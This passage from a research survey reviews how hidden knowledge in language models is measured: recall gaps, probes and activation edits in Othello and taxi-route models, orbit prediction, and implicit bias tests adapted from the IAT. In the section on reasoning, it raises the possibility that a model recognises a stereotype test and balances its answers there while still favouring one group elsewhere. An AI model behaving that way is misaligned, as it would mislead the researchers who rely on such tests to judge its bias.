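The wording of the question matters more. Ruscio and Thompson found cases in which a model answered a question correctly in one format and failed in another. Copying activations from the successful attempt into the late layers of the failed one made the correct first token rank highest in 56–89% of cases. Activations from a different question did this in at most 12%. The models had the information in these cases, and a small change to the prompt was enough to get the correct answer.

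Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same kind of failure in much larger models, using only their responses. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the missing name when given the preceding passage, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two asked about the fact in its original direction and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first.

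Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each test for 93% of facts, and its failures are unrelated. It will pass at least one of two tests for 99.5% of facts, but all four for only 75%. The actual failures were not random, however, since the models had more trouble with reverse questions but could pick the right answer from a list equally well for these and other questions. Obscure facts were also nearly as likely to be encoded as popular ones but much less likely to be recalled, often by more than 25 percentage points.

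Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The models may have inferred some of these facts rather than recalled them, so Calderon and colleagues didn't allow reasoning in their test of encoding. They suggest that a model may just need the right context to state knowledge that seems accessible only through its activations.

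No one seems to have measured K with a probe in a model larger than Qwen3-32B, and outsiders can't do so for GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't give them access to its activations. Gekhman's definition averages K over all the ways of asking a question, but the experiment used only one wording for each to save computation. Some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts might appear quickly with a different wording, which is easy to test on the smaller models.

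## World models behind accurate predictions of games and orbits

A language model that writes out legal moves in thousands of unfamiliar board games may be tracking the pieces, or it may have learned which moves tend to follow which without representing a board. Either method would produce legal moves, so the moves alone can't show which one the model uses.

Many researchers call the first possibility a world model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of whatever generated the data, such as the position on a board.

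### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore alter many squares, and the legal moves depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each move was a single token, and the model had no information about the rules or the layout of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network did so 93.29% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers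 retrained the model without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the hidden activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so training must have given the model most of what the probe was reading. This comparison was needed because the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe might compute the board from the moves.

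The linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction in the activations represents black. Linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy, and as mine, yours or empty with 99.6% accuracy.

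To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited the model's activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one chosen square, which changed the set of legal moves. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Average errors, judged by the edited board | Without the edit | With the edit |
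|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues only needed to add a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. The unreachable boards are the most convincing part of this evidence, because the model can't have learned from examples which moves follow them.

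However, the model may not depend on its internal board for every move. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the model combines the board with shortcuts.

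Later studies have found results like Othello-GPT's in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board from seven language models. Chawla and colleagues trained models on two games with different rules and found that a probe fitted to one game could be used to edit the board of the other nearly as well as that game's own probe.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

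Without the edits, the Othello probes would have shown only that the board could be decoded from the model. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could read a property from a model with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require that property.

To test for use, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the property from the activations. If h is the list of activations and P picks out the part of it in which a probe found the property, the experimenter replaces h with:

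h′ = h − Ph

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small models that predict nested brackets. In the string ([{}]), the number of open brackets, or depth, goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

Probes could partly recover the depth from a model's final layer (r = 0.67 between the estimated and true depth). Yet in models trained on harder versions of the task, removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on closing brackets. Accuracy depended instead on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, from nearly 1, while blocking attention to a random token lowered it by 0.014.

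This is a clear case of information that can be decoded but has no effect on the behaviour tested. It is weaker evidence that the models never use such information. The accuracy score covered only closing brackets, but the strings had a maximum depth, so depth also determines whether another bracket may open. And when Sharma and colleagues took the directions found by their probes out of the calculation that determines attention, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The models may therefore use some of this information earlier, to find the right bracket, and no longer depend on it by the final layer.

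The gap also occurs in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could read which broader category a concept belongs to, and whether editing that information changed the words a model predicted. Qwen3 14B often did reasonably well on the first test and poorly on the second.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can also produce the expected behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. If the network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third, then only the third contributes to the output, because the first has no effect and the second is always zero.

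Running the network on the input 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Suppose we then replace the sum of the first two values with their sum from a run on the input 5, splitting the change equally between them. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit used information from the first unit, which is disconnected, to activate the second, which is dormant. It left the third value unchanged, so it only appears to locate where the network stores its input. Copying the second value alone would have exposed the mistake, because that value is zero in both runs.

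Other researchers dispute how often this happens in real models. But a related problem is common when researchers train an edit to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying a learned part of a model's state from one input to another with copying the whole state. For small changes, if the state is split into two perpendicular parts:

effect of the part + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole

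A part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In one model that completed film reviews, a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did, so the rest would have had to move it back by about twice the effect of the whole. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the training target, so that the edit was trained to match the effect of the whole state.

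The Othello edits are less open to this objection, since Li and Nanda trained their probes only to read the board, not to change the moves. The edits also had to produce a specific new set of legal moves, which is harder than pushing the output in one direction. But an edit can also create internal states unlike any the network produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with three common kinds of edit, even when the resulting behaviour looked right. The Othello edits therefore show what the network can do with a representation, but are less certain evidence of what it ordinarily does.

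### Different routes to the same place

Implicit tests avoid this problem because they don't examine the inside of the model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

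The researchers proposed two better tests. The first, compression, applies when two sequences of moves lead to the same state. A model that tracks the state should then allow the same continuations after both. The second, distinction, applies when two sequences lead to different states. The model should then accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. To test compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one sequence and checked whether the model gave every step a probability above 1% after the other. The pair failed if any continuation did.

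"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applies its tests to models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "SW". One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random routes.

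| | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (share of true differences found) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are forced detours | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are forced detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

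Only the first two rows suggest that the three models have nearly perfect maps. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. They concluded that all three models were very far from recovering the street map.

The two versions of Othello-GPT also scored differently on these tests. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the first version still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the second only 5%. The championship version's accurate predictions had therefore made it seem to track the game better than it did.

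Compression is a severe test because even rare disagreements can make a model fail often. Suppose a model's judgments after the two sequences agree on 99.9% of individual turns, and the 30 continuations average 20 turns each. If the disagreements were scattered at random, the model would pass only about 55% of the pairs (0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). But Vafa and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the failures cluster in particular situations.

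Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, seem to have found those situations. They could identify the taxi's position from the activations of the model trained on random routes at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they picked two intersections next to the same destination that required different final turns. When they edited the activations to change the taxi's represented position from one intersection to the other, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 scenes. It chose that turn in none of the scenes without the edit, and in 8% when the edit used the activation directions for random intersections.

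So this model has a faithful map, and its behaviour depends on that map. Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap between the representations of different intersections, because the model represents more than 4,500 of them in activations of 1,600 numbers. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride if the destination is still far away. The signal for a similar intersection can then dominate, and the model produces a turn that would be legal there. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in a test like the one used to reconstruct the map.

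The researchers also found that in all 146 pairs they examined from the compression test, both routes decoded to the correct intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, though the model still almost always represented the starting position correctly. The score therefore partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is. Continuously strengthening the signal for the true position raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69. This closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score, so weak signals account for some of the failures but perhaps not all.

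The two groups disagree partly about what counts as recovering a world. Vafa and colleagues require a model to accept every valid sequence and no others, and the random-route model fails that standard whatever it represents internally. But it was wrong to infer from this model's jumbled output that its internal map was also jumbled.

It was largely right for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with varying traffic. (Vafa's figures of 91% and 92% were averages over examples, so busy intersections counted for more.) Both models also represented the direction of the destination, and editing that representation changed their turns. They apparently found nearly perfect routes by using this direction and only a poor map.

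Training data and objectives can matter more than model size. The random-route data produced much better maps, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) raised the compression score to 0.71 by also training a model to predict its own next internal state.

### What a model extrapolates from a few examples

A person who understands a game can apply that understanding to new questions about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained models can do the same. They fine-tuned the models on many small datasets and examined how they extrapolated to unseen cases. They call the method an inductive bias probe, though it fine-tunes the model rather than reading its activations.

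In a test on Othello, researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model to predict the label from the moves. If the model extrapolates from the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike, and an untrained network scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the scores were 0.62 and 0.84, so learning to play apparently did not help. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves.

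This result is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda's probes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model gives similar but distinct representations to intersections with the same legal turns. If an Othello model arranges boards in the same way, a probe can learn to tell them apart from a large set of examples, but a few examples of one board will affect the model's predictions for all the boards it represents similarly. The model may therefore represent the full board even though it does not extrapolate from it.

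The best-known experiment in the same paper concerns planets. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions but didn't explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton explained it with a force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, given only as lists of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

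In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions of the force. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass. The program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

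The comparison was not quite fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a star, because the star pulls harder on a heavier planet but that planet also takes more force to accelerate. Someone who sees only the path can work out the planet's acceleration but not the force on it. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the model could have calculated from the positions. The formulas also can't be read as laws the model has learned, because the program returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The experiment does show that the model predicted orbits accurately without learning about force in a way it could apply to a new task.

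### Ellipses in place of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's design was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of the coordinates from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

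Liu and colleagues trained new models on a simpler task, with one planet and a fixed star, and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The models that could use more positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

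A model that represents ellipses has arguably learned a world model, though not the one Vafa and colleagues tested for. Other networks also have world models organised in ways an observer might not expect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model trained on Sudoku that represents which digits each row, column and box already contains. When the researchers edited this information to rule out the digit the model was about to place, its top prediction changed in 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, although the edit only had to change the model's answer, whereas the Othello edits had to produce the right new moves.

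The orbit results don't go that far, because Liu and colleagues used only probes. Their result for force may also be less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position follows approximately from its last two positions and its acceleration a:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

If a model's activations contain its two inputs and an accurate prediction, a linear probe can combine the three to get the acceleration, even if the model never calculated a force. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that before crediting a network with a world model, researchers should rule out explanations like this one, in which the representation is a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

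The dimensions of the ellipse are harder to explain away like this, but nobody seems to have tested whether the model uses them. Researchers could test this with an edit like the ones on Othello-GPT, by lengthening the ellipse in the model's activations and checking whether the model then predicts that the planet follows the longer orbit.

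## Social stereotypes behind unbiased answers

Questions about race and gender are harder to ask directly than questions about an Othello board or a planet's orbit, which have definite answers that nobody has a reason to hide. People may not want to admit to a prejudice, or may not know they have one, so psychologists have looked for stereotypes with implicit tests. Because developers train AI models not to express prejudice, researchers have adapted the best known of these tests for language models.

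### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. In the version about racial attitudes, people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one part of the test, White faces and pleasant words share one key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another part the pairing switches, so that Black faces go with pleasant words. A person who associates Black people with unpleasant things should be slower after the switch. The score, D, is roughly:

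D = (mean time with the switched pairing − mean time with the stereotyped pairing) / standard deviation of the person's times

Someone who averages 850 milliseconds in one part and 700 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, gets a D of 0.5.

The IAT is an implicit test because participants never have to report an attitude. As with memory tests, calling it implicit doesn't mean the process behind the answers is unconscious. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) recommends using "implicit" to describe the measure, because researchers can easily agree on whether a measure is indirect but often can't agree on whether a process is automatic.

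A single IAT score is a noisy measure of a person. When people take the test twice, their scores correlate at about 0.50, which is enough for comparing groups but too low for diagnosing an individual. Averaging helps. With a reliability of r for one test, the reliability of the average of k tests should be:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For eight tests this gives 0.89, exactly what Greenwald and colleagues report for people who took eight IATs over two years.

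Critics also dispute whether a score of zero means no preference, as Greenwald and colleagues hold. Hart Blanton and others argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation above zero, in which case the usual scoring overstates the share of people with a preference for White people by about 30%. The dispute is in effect about a response criterion. Greenwald and colleagues defend their zero point with an analysis of 36 studies, which relies on a theory of how a person's associations fit together.

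IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say about their attitudes. Many psychologists have taken this to mean that the test measures something separate, but noise would also produce a weak correlation, as it did with short awareness tests in research on implicit learning. If two attitudes correlate at 0.6, and the tests of them have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the scores will correlate at about 0.38 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8)).

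Supporters and critics of the test worked together on a study that corrects for this, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,114 White Americans took several indirect tests, answered direct questions and completed laboratory tasks that measure discrimination. After the correction, implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at 0.41. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that this figure depends on the model's assumption that two of the four indirect tests, which were nearly identical versions of the IAT, had nothing in common except the attitude. A different assumption raises the correlation to about 0.74 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.92), which leaves some room for a separate implicit attitude, but much less than a correlation of 0.41 does.

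Estimates of how well the test predicts behaviour have fallen. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological responses, compared with 0.361 for self-reports. For tests about Black and White people, the figure was 0.236. A 2013 review by critics found 0.148, and Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attribute most of the difference to the reviews' different rules for including results. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, the average correlation across 250 outcomes was 0.079. In the joint study, direct questions explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained an additional 2.5% or so of the variation.

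### Two tests for language models

GPT-4 seemed unbiased when researchers asked it directly. One benchmark has questions that the accompanying text doesn't settle, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) then tested GPT-4 and seven other models in two less direct ways.

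Their first test adapts the IAT. The prompt contains two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them about home and half about work. The model has to write one of the names after each word. Let A be the words that the stereotype links to group a, and B the words that it links to group b. If N(a, A) is the number of A words that the model gives to group a, then:

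score = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

A score of 1 is fully stereotyped, 0 is neutral and −1 is the reverse of the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" or "boy" after each of seven humanities words and seven science words. It wrote "girl" after English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and "boy" after physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology, philosophy and history. Five of the seven "girl" words were humanities and five of the seven "boy" words were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

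One such list is weak evidence, because choosing between the two options at random, with equal probability, would match the stereotype for at least ten of the 14 words about 9% of the time. Another list is less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, a result that random choices would produce about once in 65,000 attempts.

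(Bai and colleagues' own illustration of the score doesn't quite follow their formula. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, they divide both numbers by seven and arrive at 0.29. But Julia has received four words in all and Ben ten, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods agree when both names get equal numbers of words.)

In the second test, the model made a decision about two people. For example, it wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Bai and colleagues designed these choices to seem harmless individually, so that only a pattern across many choices would indicate bias.

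Across about 33,600 prompts, the average word score differed significantly from zero for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with Asian and Hispanic names as the exceptions. The decisions were also significantly biased for 19 of the 21, with Buddhism and body weight as the exceptions. The models favoured gay people in both tests, so not all of these biases went against the marginalised group. The bias in decisions was modest on average. If each decision counts as 0 or 1, the reported test statistic implies that about 61% of them disadvantaged the marginalised group, where 50% would be neutral.

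To test whether the word scores predicted decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. Each additional point on the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68 (e^0.986). If a model with a score of 0 discriminated half the time, one with a score of 1 would do so about 73% of the time. This effect is larger than the IAT usually has in people, but GPT-4's completed word list was still in its context when it made the decision. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may choose Julia for the wedding workshop because of that text. Researchers could check this by giving the model a list that someone else had filled in at random. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the decisions also closely matched the word lists in subject, so the result is weak evidence about decisions on other subjects.

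### What the word test measures

The benchmark allowed GPT-4 to say that it didn't have enough information, while the word test forced it to choose, so caution alone could explain the different results, as with the observer of faint flashes. None of the models refused the word test, but they refused about 20% of the decisions.

A forced choice can also make a weak association look strong. Suppose a model gives "Julia" a probability of 55% after each home word and 45% after each work word. The score will average about 0.10 if a program samples names according to these probabilities, but it will be 1 if the program always takes the more probable name. In one of Bai and colleagues' checks, GPT-4's results were similar with both methods, so its preferences were probably stronger than in this example. The answer margin for each word would measure the strength of its preferences directly.

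The size of the effect also depends on which prompts researchers choose. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that the result should not surprise anyone. A model learns a vast number of associations from text, and further training mainly changes its responses to prompts like those in the training. Researchers who try other kinds of prompts will find stereotypes, but they have no agreed set of prompts for estimating how biased a model is overall.

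A more basic problem is that the word test has no time pressure, which is what makes responses on the IAT hard to control. The list has two obvious halves and the names differ in one obvious way, so anyone who notices this can guess the expected pattern and sort the words accordingly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch with many words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. Forty Dutch speakers assigned each of six Straattaal words and their six standard equivalents to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. They did this four times, with different names and instructions.

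People scored 0.84 on average. In 100 of the 160 completed lists, they assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with migration and every standard word to the other name. Telling them which categories the words and names belonged to made no difference, presumably because they had already worked it out. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that people were sorting by category on purpose, so for people the test mostly measures deliberate answers.

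This shows why an indirect procedure doesn't necessarily reveal an implicit process. "Indirect" describes what the experimenter asks for, and the same request can lead one person to answer by feel and another to work out a rule. The IAT's time limits make working out a rule less useful but don't prevent it. For a language model, it is unclear what would distinguish an automatic answer from a deliberate one, at least when the model writes nothing before answering. Bai and colleagues accept this and say their test doesn't show whether a bias is conscious or unconscious in models or in people.

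The same study compared indirect and direct tests of seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models sorted 75 Straattaal words and their equivalents, and rated on a 100-point scale how strongly each variety suggested a migration background. Across models and instructions, the two measures correlated at 0.58. When the prompt named the categories, the correlation was higher (the paper gives both 0.67 and 0.73). In a separate group of 83 people, IAT scores and ratings correlated at 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

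Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of test draw on partly separate processes in people and on the same learned associations in models. That may be right, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. The human correlation compares individuals, nearly all of whom made the association. Their average D was 0.99 and their ratings of the two varieties differed by 45 points, so both tests showed the association in the group as a whole, and there was little variation to correlate. The models varied much more, with word scores from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude. Some instructions also told the models to answer as a Straattaal speaker, which lowered both measures and so would have raised the correlation between them.

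A high score on the word test doesn't have to mean prejudice, either. Straattaal developed among migrants and their children, so pairing its words with Mohamed may reflect knowledge of who speaks it. The test can't distinguish knowledge of an association from approval of it. This matters less for the decision test, because recommending an applicant for a worse job leaves them worse off either way.

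### "Black" as a race and as a colour

Internal measurements suggest another explanation for some of the racial results. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 before and after alignment, further training meant to make a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Some of their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as that "black" is related to "revolver". Matching prompts had it pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

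Alignment had opposite effects on the two tests. In the version with 70 billion weights, stereotyped answers to the direct questions fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, while stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. But when the pairing task used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model made stereotyped pairings 38.5% of the time. When the prompt described the words as colours, the rate was 93.6%, close to the 91.4% without any explanation. This suggests the aligned model was treating "black" as a colour.

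The researchers tested this in the smaller model with 8 billion weights. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then calculated:

race-blind score = rise in the probability of "color" − rise in the probability of "race"

The aligned model scored 0.188, nearly the same as when the original prompt was explicitly about colour (0.189). For names it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022, which showed no clear lean towards either meaning.

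Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model suppresses racial stereotypes only when it represents "black" and "white" as racial. To test this, they replaced its activations for those words with ones from a prompt about race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered the rate to 42.4%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect in late ones, so disturbing the model probably wasn't the only reason for the fall.

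This is good evidence that how the model reads the words affects its pairings, but it also makes the original bias harder to interpret. A model that links "black" with "revolver" because revolvers are often black has not clearly expressed a racial stereotype. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased anyway, because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. That standard is defensible for judging a model's output, but a pairing that meets it isn't evidence of a hidden racial attitude. The tests with names are better evidence of one, and in those tests Bai and colleagues still found some bias against African and Arab names, though less than with the word "black".

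The internal evidence also comes from the aligned 8B model, which doesn't show the gap that the evidence is supposed to explain. This model gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Fine-tuning the 8B model's early layers reduced its rate to 11.5%, which supports the idea that representing race helps the model suppress stereotypes. But the larger model's neutral answers and stereotyped pairings may not have the same cause.

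### Reasoning before the answer

If a model suppresses stereotypes when it represents a task as being about race or gender, letting it reason first might help it do so. Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai's word test to models from four companies, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, and tested each one 50 times per model and condition.

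| Average word score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning reduced the scores by more than two thirds for OpenAI's models and Claude, but hardly changed them for the other two. The comparison is cleanest for Claude, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, which may also differ in their safety training.

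Reasoning seems to weaken only the associations that developers have trained models to avoid. Apsel and Jones tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as "restore" and "cause". The models tended to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning didn't reduce this tendency in any of them. Consistent with Sun's account, the effect of reasoning across the four families was strongest for race and guilt, a well-known harmful stereotype, and absent for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other meanings.

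The lower scores may not mean the models are less biased. A model that recognises a test of stereotypes while reasoning could balance its answers on that test and still favour one group elsewhere. Apsel and Jones raise this possibility but didn't analyse the models' written reasoning, which might show whether the models had identified the purpose of the task.

### Stated and enacted gender patterns

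A test of bias in ordinary use would look at what models produce when nobody asks about groups. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' answers about gender roles with the characters they write. They first asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models the same questions, and also had them write material for films, podcasts and other media about a person in each role, using prompts that did not mention gender.

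When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that closely matched those of people in each country (an average correlation of 0.81). But averaged over the 22 roles, the male share rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in their stories. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often men" into a share. The shift remained when they scored both tests on the same three-point scale.

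Even a model with consistent beliefs would probably show some difference between its descriptions and its stories. A story needs a particular protagonist, so a model that estimates that 60% of people in a job are men might write about a man every time. That would exaggerate existing patterns, but it can't explain why the models described cooks as mostly women and then wrote them as mostly men. Films and television are a more likely source, since about three quarters of their characters are men. The one model that shifted towards women, UlizaLlama3, had received further training on conversations mainly with pregnant women and new mothers.

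Outside the United States, the shift was small and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but absent in Hausa. Testing only in English would have missed most of the shift.

The models' accurate answers about gender roles did not carry over to their stories, much as correct answers about what Mary knew often failed to carry over to predictions of what she would do. Reminding the models didn't reliably help here. When the prompt asked for balanced representation, GPT-5.1 wrote about so many women that the correlation between its characters and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking it to match the actual demographics of each role avoided this but didn't reliably improve the results. Kazemi and colleagues use "implicit" only as a label for the story method, and their study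 doesn't depend on any claim about hidden attitudes. It measures bias in the text people would read, whatever the cause.

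## Influences on an answer that the model does not mention

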